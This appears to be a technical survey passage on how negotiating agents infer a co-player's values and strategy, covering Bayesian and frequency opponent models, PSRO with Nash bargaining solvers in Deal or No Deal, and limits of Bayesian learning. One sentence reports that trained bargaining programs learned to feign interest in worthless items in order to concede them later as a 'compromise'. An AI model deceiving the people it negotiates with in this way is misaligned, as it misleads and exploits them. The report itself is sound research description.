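Suppose a co-player is negotiating over price and delivery date. In round 4, it proposes its ideal price and a delivery date that it rates at 0.4. If price matters more to it, the bid is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is the value the agent predicted. If delivery matters more, the bid is worth only 0.6. With σ at 0.1, the bid is 7.4 times as likely under the first hypothesis, so an agent that started with even odds would become 88% sure that price matters more. But if the co-player actually concedes 0.1 per round, the prediction for round 4 should be 0.6, and the same bid is equally strong evidence that delivery matters more.

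The strength of the evidence depends on σ. The ratio in this example would be only 1.6 to 1 if σ were 0.2, and nearly 3,000 to 1 if σ were 0.05. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that an agent that is too certain of the co-player's concessions may draw wrong conclusions. They accept that steady concession isn't always realistic, but argue that a negotiator typically has to concede something to get a deal.

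In the tests, the agent compared bids that were equally good for itself and chose the one it expected the co-player to like best. In one test, with four issues and 810,000 possible deals, the learning agent played the dealer and got a payoff of 0.83, while the buyer got 0.76. When the dealer conceded without modelling the buyer, the dealer got 0.64 and the buyer got 0.56, so both sides gained from the model. A dealer that used public knowledge of the domain but treated all issues as equally important came much closer to the learning agent's result, with 0.78 for itself and 0.77 for the buyer. The co-player used the same strategy in every test, so the results don't show how well the method works against very different bargaining styles.

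The full method also becomes too slow as the number of issues grows. With ten possible ratings for each issue, five issues give 12 million combinations of rankings and ratings. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore made a scalable version that learns each weight and each rating separately. With ten candidates for each weight and rating, ten issues need only 200 hypotheses. In a test on a labour dispute with ten issues and about seven million possible deals, this version reached a better deal than its rivals. But without prior knowledge of the domain, it sometimes made bids that were worse for both sides than earlier ones.

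### Bayesian models against simple counts

An agent can also estimate a co-player's priorities by counting. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic version, the frequency model. Whenever the co-player leaves an issue unchanged from one offer to the next, the agent adds 1 − t to that issue's score, where t is the share of the negotiation time that has passed. The agent then divides each score by the total to get the issue's weight. To rate the options within an issue, it counts how often each one appears in the co-player's offers and divides by the count for the most frequent option. If a car buyer has asked for red in eight offers and blue in two, red gets a rating of 1 and blue gets 0.25.

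This method has no explicit likelihood, but it still assumes a strategy in which the co-player changes its position less often on the issues that matter to it and asks more often for the options it likes. The method also typically needs many offers to give reliable results, although Kuru and colleagues note that it has shown promise in shorter negotiations with people.

The main testing ground for both approaches has been the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly tournament between programs that don't know one another's preferences. According to the survey by Baarslag and colleagues, Bayesian learning and frequency counts are among the entrants' most popular ways of estimating them. But Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* that the top three agents in both 2010 and 2011 did not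 model the co-player, yet outperformed agents that did.

Modelling a co-player may hurt an agent's bargaining in two ways. A poor model can lead the agent to make offers that the co-player dislikes. When the deadline is in real time, an agent that spends longer on its model also has less time to explore possible deals. This second problem affects Bayesian models most, since they generally need far more computation than models based on counts.

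Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix write in *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* that frequency models outperform more complex ones, including Bayesian models, despite requiring less computation. However, a tournament score is only indirect evidence about a model, because it also depends on the agent's rules for making and accepting offers. Comparing each model's estimates with the co-player's true values is a more direct test.

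### Assuming only that the co-player tends to concede

A Bayesian agent can learn a co-player's values without assuming how quickly it concedes. The survey by Baarslag and colleagues describes an early method by Buffett and Spencer for negotiations over sets of objects. If a co-player first asks for X and Y and later settles for X and Z, the agent infers from the order of the two bids alone that the co-player values Y more than Z.

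Chang and Fujita (2023), in *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, built a similar idea into the scalable model of Hindriks and Tykhonov. They assume only that the co-player tends to concede over time. The likelihood of a bid, given the previous bid and a hypothesis h, is proportional to:

exp(−δ ÷ (2σ²)), where δ = max(0, U(bid | h) − U(previous bid | h))

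A hypothesis fits poorly only if it implies that the co-player's new bid is better for the co-player than its last one. Concessions of any size count equally.

Suppose the co-player in the price-and-delivery example now accepts a price it rates at 0.8 in return for a delivery date it rates at 0.7. If price matters more, the bid's value to the co-player has fallen from 0.80 to 0.77, an ordinary concession. If delivery matters more, the value has risen from 0.60 to 0.73, which is unlikely for a co-player that tends to concede. The agent can therefore infer that price probably matters more, without knowing how fast the co-player concedes. If the co-player had instead conceded only on delivery, the value would have fallen under both hypotheses, and the agent would have learned nothing about which issue matters more.

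Chang and Fujita tested their model on bids from 27 simulated agents over 5,000 rounds. The agents used nine strategies, each at three levels of random noise. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and true values of possible bids, averaged over the whole negotiation. A perfect estimate would score 1, and a negative score means the model tends to rate bad bids above good ones. The two counting methods come from the competition agents CUHKAgent and HardHeaded.

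| When the co-player concedes | Chang and Fujita | Earlier Bayesian model | CUHKAgent counts | HardHeaded counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly at the start | 0.78 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.48 |
| At a steady rate | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Mostly near the deadline | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Average over all nine strategies | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

Both Bayesian models consider the same hypotheses about values, so the improvement from 0.35 to 0.71 comes from the new likelihood. On average, the earlier model was about as accurate as HardHeaded's counts and clearly less accurate than CUHKAgent's, which fits the earlier model's poor reputation in tournaments.

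The first row shows how badly a model can fail when its assumptions are wrong. That co-player's target falls from 1 to 0.37 in the first 1% of the negotiation and to 0.07 by halfway, so almost all of its bids are ones it likes very little. This is probably why the counting methods, which treat frequent requests as favourites, get its preferences backwards.

CUHKAgent's counts were more accurate than the new model against five of the nine strategies over the whole negotiation. The new model was more accurate against six in the last 250 rounds, which Chang and Fujita consider more important because it is often wise to wait for further concessions. But all 27 agents followed a downward trend apart from the noise, so the new model's assumption was largely true of them. The test didn't include a co-player that deliberately made misleading bids.

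More recent work adds further assumptions. *BDI-based Opponent Modeling and Strategy Generation for Multi-Issue Negotiation (Student Abstract)* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a belief-desire-intention model in which "belief" is an analysis of the offers so far, "desire" is an estimate of the co-player's values and "intention" is a forecast of its next offer. To estimate the values, the agent multiplies the prior by three likelihoods. The first is higher for values under which the co-player has conceded steadily, the second is higher for values under which its early bids were good for it, and the third depends on how its counter-offers improve, judged by their similarity to other offers. All three use the same bids, so multiplying them as if they were separate evidence could make the agent overconfident.

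The resulting forecasts were more accurate than those of three simpler models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in predicting the next offer's value to the co-player was 0.134, compared with 0.165 to 0.204 for the others. In negotiations over 45 sets of issues against 12 other programs, the complete agent earned an average of 0.753, while the best of the other programs, Atlas3, earned 0.628. The programs also differed in how they made and accepted offers, so Ma and colleagues' result doesn't show how much of the difference came from better inference.

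### Predicting moves without learning values

An agent doesn't always need to separate values from strategy. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) studies a repeated game like the simultaneous version of the ten-point game. The agent in it predicts the co-player's next demand directly. It counts how often each response has followed each combination of a situation and its own move. The prior is a set of starting counts. For example, if two responses are possible and each has a starting count of one, an agent that has seen the first six times and the second twice gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

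The agent can choose a best response from these predictions alone, without a theory of how people concede. But it has to assume that the co-player will keep responding the same way, and it can learn how the co-player responds to a move only by making that move. In the ball example, an agent that had counted seven demands in ten could predict the next demand fairly well, but it would have no basis for guessing whether the co-player would swap the ball for something else.

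To predict that, the agent needs types that combine values with strategies, like the four in the ball example. If the co-player also talks about its priorities, its messages are further evidence, though a grabbing co-player may exaggerate. But the number of types grows quickly, since 1,000 hypotheses about values and 20 strategies already make 20,000 types. In large games, an agent can instead use a trained program that generates likely values from the moves so far.

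## How can an agent generate its own candidate strategies and update on them in a large game?

An expert can write down a Conceder, a Hardliner and a Matcher for the ten-point game, but a few hand-written strategies cover very little of a game with trillions of possible situations. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that generates its own candidate strategies through training. The system also learns to guess a co-player's hidden values from the offers so far, and it plans its moves using its beliefs about both the co-player's strategy and those values. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2025) is a later version of the same work.

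### Deal or No Deal

The system's main test was a bargaining game, Deal or No Deal. Two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private value for each kind of item, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. They take turns proposing a split, for up to five turns each. If they agree, each player scores the value of the items it receives, and otherwise both score nothing.

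In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues used the game to study bargaining in ordinary language and collected 5,808 conversations between people. Under their rules, every kind of item has value to at least one player, and at least one kind has value to both, so the players can't both score 10. Some of their trained programs learned to feign interest in an item they didn't value so they could later give it up as a "compromise". Li and colleagues kept the items and values but removed the conversation, so their players communicate only through proposals.

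Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. There are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 ways to split it. The agent values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing. Before any offer, it can already work out a good deal about the co-player, who must place some value on the balls and whose values must also add up to 10. Only eight combinations fit:

| Value to the co-player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
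|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The book | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Each hat | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Each ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The game is large because there are so many possible sequences of offers. Li and colleagues found 142 possible sets of values for each player and, from 10,000 games between random players, an average of about 23.5 legal moves per turn. An information state is everything a player knows when it has to move, which here means its own values and the offers so far. Li and colleagues estimate that the first player has about 13 trillion information states and the second about 560 billion.

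### Growing a population of strategies

The system generates its candidate strategies with Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a training method introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). An "oracle" here is a best response that PSRO adds to its population of strategies.

Each player starts with a single strategy, typically one that moves at random. The program plays the two sides' strategies against each other and records the average payoffs in a table. A component called the meta-strategy solver uses the table to give each strategy a weight. Then, for each player, the program uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to train a new strategy that earns as much as it can against co-players drawn at random according to those weights. The program adds the new strategies to the table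 and repeats the cycle.

In the simultaneous version of the ten-point game, the first strategy added can determine which strategies the population later gains. Against a co-player that demands a random whole number from 0 to 10, demands of 5 and 6 both earn 30/11 points (about 2.7), and no other demand earns more. Suppose both players add "demand 6" to their populations. If the solver gives equal weight to "random" and "demand 6", the best response is to demand 4, so the population soon contains a greedy strategy and one that gives way to it. If both players had added "demand 5" instead, the best response would always be to demand 5 again, as long as the solver gave "demand 5" some weight. The population would never gain a strategy that insists on 6, so an agent that drew its candidates from that population would have no good description of a co-player who does.

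The choice of solver also matters. If all the weight goes to the newest strategy, each new strategy learns to beat only the last one. Equal weights turn PSRO into a version of fictitious play. The weights can also come from a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, as in the older double oracle algorithm. Lanctot and colleagues argued that fictitious play ignores how well the existing strategies perform and can keep producing the same responses. They also argued that a strategy that trains only against an equilibrium can overfit to it and do badly in situations the equilibrium never reaches. As a compromise, they gave every strategy at least a small weight, so that each new strategy trains against the whole population. In the Deal or No Deal experiments, the minimum was 0.5%.

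### From weights to a prior

When the agent infers a co-player's strategy during play, it also uses each strategy's weight as the prior probability that the co-player is using that strategy. PSRO ran for 15 to 20 rounds and added one strategy per player each round, so the agent ended up with about 20 candidates without anybody writing a strategy by hand.

Weights that are good for training may not make a good prior, because the solver calculates them from the payoffs the strategies earn against one another, which are not evidence of how often a stranger would use each one. A broad prior at least leaves the agent room to learn. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends a strategy to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. One of the solvers, maximum Gini correlated equilibrium, picks the equilibrium of this kind that spreads probability most evenly. Li and colleagues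 suggest that such broad priors may have helped some of their agents adapt to different co-players, but they didn't test this separately.

Work on better solvers has mostly aimed to make strategies less exploitable, meaning that a best response gains less against them. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a solver's code, kept the versions that lowered exploitability, and then simplified the result by hand. Both the evolved solver and the simplified one ranked in the top three against earlier solvers on all 18 test games, and achieved the lowest exploitability on 12. The tests used games such as poker and liar's dice, and the researchers left cooperative games for later work. A mixture of strategies that is hard to beat at poker may still be a poor guide to how a stranger negotiates.

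### The Nash bargaining solution

For negotiation, Li and colleagues designed solvers around the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It is the outcome with the highest Nash bargaining score:

score = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two players' expected payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get without a deal. In the ten-point game, d₁ and d₂ are zero. A five-five split scores 25, a seven-three split scores 21, and a nine-one split scores 9, although each totals ten points.

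Nash derived the solution from conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. It must be Pareto-efficient, so neither player could gain without the other losing. It must treat the players alike if their positions are alike. It must stay the same if a player's payoffs are measured on a different scale, or if options the players wouldn't have chosen are removed. These conditions don't describe how the players reach the settlement. Game theorists later showed that, under certain assumptions, self-interested players who take turns making offers reach the same outcome.

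The Nash bargaining score is also higher when the players share a disputed item fairly. Suppose the co-player in Deal or No Deal values the book at 4, hats at 0 and balls at 2. The agent should get the hats and the co-player the balls, which gives them 6 points each. The agent also values the book at 4, so whoever gets it has 10 points and the other has 6, for a Nash bargaining score of 60. If they toss a coin for the book, each can expect 8 points and the score rises to 64.

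As a meta-strategy solver, the method looks for the probability distribution x over pairs of strategies in the payoff table that gives the highest score. It works with the logarithm of the score:

g(x) = log(u₁(x) − d₁) + log(u₂(x) − d₂)

A larger product always has a larger logarithm, so both have their maximum at the same x. The logarithm helps because it turns the product into a sum of concave functions, which is itself concave, so an algorithm that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower peak. The product isn't concave, which causes trouble for most standard solvers for this type of problem.

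The algorithm starts with equal probabilities and takes small steps in the direction that increases g fastest. After each step, it moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that the highest value of g found so far approaches the maximum, and that taking four times as many steps roughly halves the largest possible error. The proof assumes that every outcome beats no deal by some fixed margin and that the players can coordinate their choices, as they do when they toss a coin for the book. If each player chooses independently, g may not be concave and the guarantee no longer holds.

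To compare the solvers, Li and colleagues used Colored Trails, a game in which three players trade coloured chips and then spend them to move across a board towards a flag. Two players each make an offer to the third, without seeing each other's chips, and the third accepts one offer or neither. A player's score falls by 25 points for each step between it and the flag and rises by 10 for each chip it has. Its payoff is the change in its score over the game.

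They measured how far the average outcome fell short of the Pareto-efficient outcomes on boards that the agents had not trained on. The solver that maximised the Nash bargaining score over coordinated strategies came closest, by 3 points, and five of the six best solvers used the Nash bargaining solution in some form. The players in this test used ordinary reinforcement learning without tree search, because the game has few moves. The result is therefore evidence about how to build a population, but it doesn't show how well an agent can infer a co-player's strategy.

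Different solvers performed best in Deal or No Deal. When Li and colleagues ran tournaments among 113 agents, the most cooperative agent had trained with equal weights and the fairest with a maximum Gini correlated equilibrium. Both still used the Nash bargaining score, but as the quantity to maximise during search.

### Sampling values and computing strategies

Generative Best Response is the part of the system that trains each new strategy, and the agent can use the same procedure during a real negotiation. At each decision, two things are hidden from the agent: the co-player's values and its strategy. The procedure splits the joint belief about them into two factors:

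Pr(h, π | s) = Pr(h | s) × Pr(π | h)

Here s is the agent's information state, π is the co-player's strategy, and h is the full history of the game, including the co-player's hidden values. All three probabilities also depend on the prior σ over the population.

A neural network approximates the first factor. An earlier method calculated it exactly by listing every history that fits what the agent has seen and working out how likely the co-player was to produce each one, which takes too long in many large games. The network instead learns from practice games, where the training program has access to the co-player's true values. Each position in a practice game therefore pairs what the agent could see with those values. The practice co-players come from the population in proportion to their weights, so the network learns to average over the ways a co-player might bargain.

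In Deal or No Deal, the network takes in 309 numbers that describe the information state. It returns three sets of probabilities, one for each kind of item, over the possible values from 0 to 10. The agent draws a value from each set. If those values don't make the pool worth 10 points in total, the agent replaces them with the nearest combination that does. With one book, two hats and three balls, for example, values of 4, 1 and 1 total only 9 points, so the agent changes them to 5, 1 and 1.

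The agent has to sample the values first, because the offers each strategy in the population makes depend on them. It then computes the second factor exactly by applying Bayes' rule to the co-player's moves, with σ as the prior.

Suppose the population has three strategies. Random makes any of the 24 proposals with equal probability and has a prior of 0.2. Grabber always asks for everything, and Picker asks for exactly the items it values. Each has a prior of 0.4. The co-player opens by asking for the book and all three balls. The posterior now depends on which values the agent has sampled:

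| Sampled values (book, hat, ball) | Random | Grabber | Picker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If hats are worthless to the co-player, Picker would make exactly this offer. If hats have some value to the co-player, Picker would have asked for them too, so only Random could have made this offer.

A poor sampler can therefore make the agent's beliefs about strategies wrong even when the Bayesian step is exact. Suppose the eight combinations of values were equally likely at the start. After the opening offer, an exact calculation gives a probability of 97% that hats are worthless to the co-player, and only 5% that the co-player is Random. If the sampler ignored the offer and still drew all eight combinations equally often, the co-player would value hats in five out of eight samples. Averaging over those samples, the agent would give Random a probability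 of 63%.

Like the strategies in this example, most of those in the Deal or No Deal experiments are rigid. Each trained strategy makes the move that its own network rates highest and, unless two moves tie, gives every other move a probability of zero. For a given sample of values, one unusual offer can therefore rule out all the trained strategies and leave only a random one.

### One decision, step by step

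HBA averages over every type and every move within its planning depth, which would take far too long here. Generative Best Response uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each move by simulating possible continuations. Each simulation has six steps:

1. The network samples the co-player's values, say 4 for the book, 0 for each hat and 2 for each ball.
2. The agent computes the posterior over strategies for those values and draws one, probably Picker.
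3. The agent tries a move in the simulation. It chooses the move with the highest sum of two terms: the move's average payoff so far, and a bonus for moves that it has rarely tried or that a second network, the policy network, considers promising.
4. The sampled strategy replies as it would with the sampled values, and the simulated negotiation continues.
5. If the simulation reaches an ending, the agent uses the actual payoff. If it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the agent adds the position and uses an estimate from a third network, the value network.
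6. The agent adds the result to the record of every move it made along the way.

The rule in step 3 is:

average payoff + c × p × √N ÷ (n + 1)

Here p is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move there, and c sets the size of the bonus. After 300 simulations, the agent plays the move the search tried most often.

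In the example, the co-player's opening offer leaves the agent with two hats, worth 6 points. The agent could accept, or it could counter by asking for the book as well and leaving the balls to the co-player, which would give it 10 points. If a refusal always meant no deal, the counter-offer would be worth making only if the co-player would accept it more than 60% of the time. An early refusal loses the agent less because the two can keep negotiating, and the simulations include those later offers.

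This search also accounts for what the agent would learn from a reply. Each position in the tree contains only what the agent could see, so simulations with different hidden values and strategies pass through the same position if the visible offers match. When the simulated co-player refuses an offer, only simulations whose sampled strategy would refuse continue from there, so their average payoff reflects an updated belief. The agent can therefore estimate the value of a probing offer, which the original version of HBA did not account for.

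But 300 simulations are few for this game, since one move by each side allows about 550 combinations. The policy network has to direct the search to a small share of them, and the value network has to estimate how most of the later bargaining would turn out. Both networks learned from games against the population, so they and the posterior could all be wrong about a co-player unlike any in that population.

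The agent's search can also maximize something other than its own payoff. Li and colleagues tried four objectives: the agent's payoff, that payoff minus half of any shortfall relative to the co-player's, the sum of both payoffs, and the Nash bargaining score. A deal worth 6 points to the agent and 10 to the co-player would score 6, 4, 16 and 60 respectively. Under every objective but the first, the sampled values affect both how the agent scores a deal and how it expects the co-player to reply.

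Only some agents from this training infer their co-player's strategy during play. Li and colleagues tested two ways of turning a trained population into a single player. "Rational planning" agents keep updating the joint belief and run the search before each move. They assume the co-player draws its strategy from the training population with the training weights. "Self-posterior" agents choose among their own stored strategies, with probabilities that depend on how well each fits their own past moves. Of the four PSRO agents that later played against people, the cooperative and fair ones used rational planning and the two competitive ones did not.

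### How much the sampler matters

Li and colleagues tested the sampling network by replacing it with other ways of guessing the co-player's values. They trained a best response with each sampler against three co-players: one that moved at random, one that had learned to beat the random player, and one that had learned by playing against itself. They also trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement-learning agent that used neither search nor a sampler.

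| Method | How it guesses the co-player's values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True state | Uses the real values | Among the best |
| Exact posterior | Calculates the probabilities exactly | Among the best |
| Learned network | Samples from the trained network | About as good as uniform at first, later as good as the two best |
| Uniform | Draws any legal combination with equal probability | Between the best and the two bad samplers |
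| Two bad samplers | Always use the first, or always the last, legal combination in a database | Worse than uniform |
| DQN | Makes no guess and doesn't search | Slower to learn, and weaker against the self-trained player |

Search helped even with an imperfect sampler. Against the two weaker co-players, the search methods reached a high payoff after a few practice games, while DQN needed many more games to match search with the uniform sampler. Against the self-trained co-player, DQN had still not caught up after 20,000 games. The search was otherwise the same, so the learned network's improvement over uniform sampling must come from the information in the offers.

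The experiment included the true state and the exact posterior to show the best that a sampler could do. A real agent can't see the true state, and in most large games it can't calculate the exact posterior either. It can in this game because, apart from the strategy, only three small numbers are hidden. The experiment shows that the network can learn a good approximation in a game where one isn't strictly necessary. It doesn't show whether the network would do as well in games where nobody can calculate the exact posterior.

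The comparison also doesn't test how well the agent infers its co-player's strategy, because each best response trained against one fixed co-player and so had only one strategy to consider. The high payoffs are evidence that the agent samples hidden values well, but they don't show how often it would identify the right strategy from a population of 20, or how much it would gain by doing so.

An agent playing Deal or No Deal would have little time to infer its co-player's strategy, because it sees at most five of the co-player's moves. It sees the fifth only if the co-player went first, and by then it can only accept or refuse. If the agent goes first, it bases its opening offer on its prior alone. Five moves could still be enough to tell 20 rigid strategies apart, since each move is a choice among about 24 options and a single mismatch rules a strategy out. That holds only if the strategies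 would make different offers in the same situation and the co-player is using one of them.

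## When do the beliefs come out right, and what happens when no candidate fits?

An agent can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still end up with false beliefs, because the rule only moves probability among the candidate strategies the agent started with. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if one of those candidates is right, the agent's forecasts in an infinitely repeated game become accurate in the long run.

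### Accurate forecasts without knowledge of the strategy

Their theorem requires that every event with a positive chance of happening also has positive probability under the agent's belief. The simplest way to meet this condition is for the prior to contain a grain of truth, which means that it gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the co-player is really using. Then, for any margin ε above zero, there is a time after which every possible continuation of the game satisfies:

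(1 − ε) × agent's probability ≤ true probability ≤ (1 + ε) × agent's probability

This covers the whole future of the game as well as the next move. Albrecht and colleagues extended the result to games whose state changes, by treating the changes as moves by an extra player.

The theorem gives no bound on how long the forecasts take to become accurate. It also covers only the play that occurs, so an agent can forecast perfectly without ever identifying its co-player's type. Albrecht and colleagues show this with two punishing types that an agent can't tell apart if it always cooperates. Both types cooperate as long as the agent cooperated in the previous round. After a defection, the milder type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the harsher type with probability 0.5.

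As in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, the agent can't tell the types apart while it cooperates. Suppose it considers them equally likely and defects once, and the co-player starts punishing immediately. Immediate punishment is five times as likely under the harsher type, so the agent's probability for that type rises to 0.83. From then on, both types defect in every round, so the agent gets no further evidence. It predicts each move correctly for the rest of the game but still gives the other type a probability of 0.17.

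The doubt matters if the agent wants to know how much it would lose by defecting. Similarly, a buyer who never makes a very low offer may predict a seller's replies well for years without learning how likely such an offer is to make the seller walk out.

### How little five moves guarantee

In a short negotiation, a limit on the agent's total forecasting error is more useful than a guarantee about the long run. The log loss of a forecast, measured in nats, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the agent gave to the move that occurred. The losses over several moves add up to −ln(M), where M is the probability the agent gave to the whole sequence.

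M is an average over the types, weighted by the prior. If the true type has prior probability w and gives the sequence probability P, then M is at least w × P. So, compared with an agent that knew the true type from the start:

total excess log loss = ln(P ÷ M) ≤ ln(1/w)

With 100 equally likely candidates, w is 1/100 and the limit is 4.6 nats, however long the game lasts. Over 1,000 moves, this averages less than 0.005 nats per move, so nearly all the forecasts must be close to those of an agent that knew the true type. Over five moves, it averages 0.92 nats per move, which would allow the agent to give each actual move only 40% of the probability that the true type gave it.

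Suppose each of the five moves is either a hold or a concession, and the co-player's true type determines which. An agent that gives each option a 50% probability every time loses 0.69 nats per move, or 3.5 in total, which is within the limit even though the agent has learned nothing.

The limit is more informative when the co-player has more options. With 24 possible offers per move, as in the Deal or No Deal example, uniform guessing would lose 15.9 nats over five moves, so an agent with the true type among its 100 candidates must do much better. But it could still lose all 4.6 nats that the limit allows on the first offer or two, when it has to choose its own first offers.

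By Bayes' rule, P ÷ M also equals the true type's posterior divided by its prior, so the excess loss measures how far the agent's belief in the true type has moved. In the three-type example, two holds raised the probability of the Hardliner type from 0.20 to 0.78. If the co-player was a Hardliner, the agent's excess loss was 0.89 nats on the first hold and 0.47 on the second, out of a maximum total of 1.61.

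### Co-players that change type

The guarantee assumes that one candidate describes the co-player throughout. A co-player that learns can meet this condition, since a strategy may depend on the whole history. A co-player that switches at random between simple types meets it only if one of the candidates includes the switching.

In an example by Albrecht and colleagues, one type always plays A, another always plays B, and a fair coin flip before each round decides which one plays. Once the agent has seen both actions, each type has a likelihood of zero. The usual posterior, which multiplies the probabilities of the moves, is then zero divided by zero.

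Giving each type a small chance of an untypical move avoids the zeros but can leave the agent confident and wrong. Suppose each type makes the other's move 5% of the time. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 19, and each B divides them by 19. If the coin produces 55 A's and 45 B's in 100 rounds, the odds are about six trillion to one. The agent now gives A a 95% probability on the next move, when the true probability is 50%.

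Albrecht and colleagues therefore consider a "sum posterior", which adds the probabilities of the moves instead of multiplying them:

P(type | moves) is proportional to P(type) × the sum, over all moves, of P(move | type, history so far)

In the coin example, each type's sum is the number of times its action has occurred, so the posterior approaches the correct 50–50 split.

This method can fail with a co-player that never changes. Suppose the co-player always plays A, and the other candidate plays A or B with equal probability. After t moves, the sums are t for the true type and t/2 for the false one. With equal priors, the agent gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, instead of the correct 1 and 0. More evidence doesn't help, because the ratio between the sums stays the same. The usual product posterior reaches 0.97 for the true type after five moves and continues towards 1.

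The sum posterior would also do badly in the three-type bargaining example. After one hold, it gives the Hardliner a probability of 0.49, the same as the product posterior, but that probability stays at 0.49 after any number of further holds.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior reaches the correct probabilities if, in the long run, no two types choose the same action and no type randomises. They think designers should choose types that behave differently anyway, since similar types add little to a plan, and note that learning programs often randomise less as they gain experience. The Conceder and the Matcher violate both conditions, because both randomise and usually concede after a concession.

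With several co-players, the agent may also need to learn how their types are correlated. Suppose exactly one of two sellers is tough each day, chosen at random with equal probability. A posterior that treats the sellers as independent gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, including the two that never occur. Scoring the combinations directly solves this problem, but their number grows exponentially with the number of co-players.

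An agent can also use hypotheses that allow the co-player to change. In *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, Damer and Gini studied two players who face a new, randomly generated game each time. The co-player has an "attitude" between −1 and 1, the weight it gives to the agent's payoff relative to its own. The agent keeps 400 weighted guesses about this attitude and reweights them after each of the co-player's moves by how well they predicted it. When too few guesses carry most of the weight, the agent draws a new set close to the successful ones and adds some random variation, so its estimate can follow a changing attitude.

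The forecasts remained useful when the attitude drifted. Even with very large random steps, they were about as good as picking the right one of 16 actions in 55% of games. Sudden changes were much harder. If the co-player had more than a 5% chance per game of drawing a completely new attitude, the agent could not learn because the changes came too close together. A 5% chance means one change every 20 games on average. Many negotiations are shorter than that, so an agent may have little chance of keeping up with a co-player who changes during one.

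### When every candidate is wrong

If none of the candidates is right, the posterior usually settles on the one that fits the moves best. Suppose that, over a series of negotiations, the agent concedes 50 times and the co-player responds by holding firm 30 times. The co-player's true probability of holding firm is 0.6, while the Conceder, Hardliner and Matcher hold firm with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. With the original priors, the agent becomes 99.8% sure that it faces a Matcher, so it expects the co-player to hold firm 30% of the time, when the actual rate is 60%.

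The agent can't detect its mistake from the posterior alone. As Albrecht and colleagues explain, a posterior compares the candidates only with one another, so a probability close to 1 means only that the agent has discarded the other candidates. To find out whether the remaining candidate is accurate, the agent has to compare that candidate's predictions directly with the co-player's moves.

In this example, a real Matcher would hold firm about 15 times in 50, and rarely more than 22, so a count of 30 is strong evidence against the hypothesis. Simple counts work here because the predicted probability is always 0.3. When a type's predictions change with the history, the agent needs a more general test.

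Albrecht and colleagues' test runs during play. The agent scores each observed move, for example by dividing the move's probability under the hypothesis by the probability of the most likely move under that hypothesis. Under the Matcher hypothesis, a concession scores 1 and a hold scores 0.43. A real Matcher would average 0.83, but the co-player in the example averages 0.66.

To judge whether such a gap could be due to chance, the agent uses the hypothesis to generate many artificial series of moves for the same history. It scores these and fits a curve to the distribution of the differences, which can be lopsided early in the game. From this curve it calculates an approximate p-value, a measure of how unusual the real score would be if the hypothesis were true, and it rejects the hypothesis if the value is below a chosen threshold. An agent can combine several scores, since behaviour that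 looks normal on one may look odd on another. It can also test its whole belief by treating the weighted mixture of types as a single hypothesis. Albrecht and colleagues report high accuracy with little computation.

A short negotiation may still contain too little evidence for any test. If the co-player holds firm three times in five, the agent can't rule out a Matcher, because a real Matcher has a 16% chance of holding firm at least that often. When the agent rejects its candidates, it can look for new ones or switch to a cautious default. For the last offer in the ten-point game, the default could be to offer 7 and keep 3, which every type in the example would accept.

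Wrong candidates are sometimes harmless. Albrecht and colleagues imagine a co-player that plays left, right, left, right, and an agent whose task is to match its move once. The agent considers two wrong types, one that always plays right and one that plays left, right, right. Both correctly predict the second move, so the agent succeeds by that move. But if its only candidate plays right, left, right, left, the agent always chooses the wrong side and keeps expecting to succeed next time.

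They also give a general condition, called probabilistic bisimulation, under which errors are harmless. It compares the agent with an ideal one that always knows the true types. If the two move between equivalent situations with the same probabilities, they are equally likely to finish the task within any given time. The designer needs to know the true types to check this, so the designer can test a system this way before use, but the check can't replace a test during play.

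### Co-players that are also predicting the agent

An agent is especially likely to have the wrong candidates when its co-player is doing the same kind of inference. An accurate model must then include the co-player's own model of the agent, which brings back the infinite regress that Harsanyi wanted to avoid.

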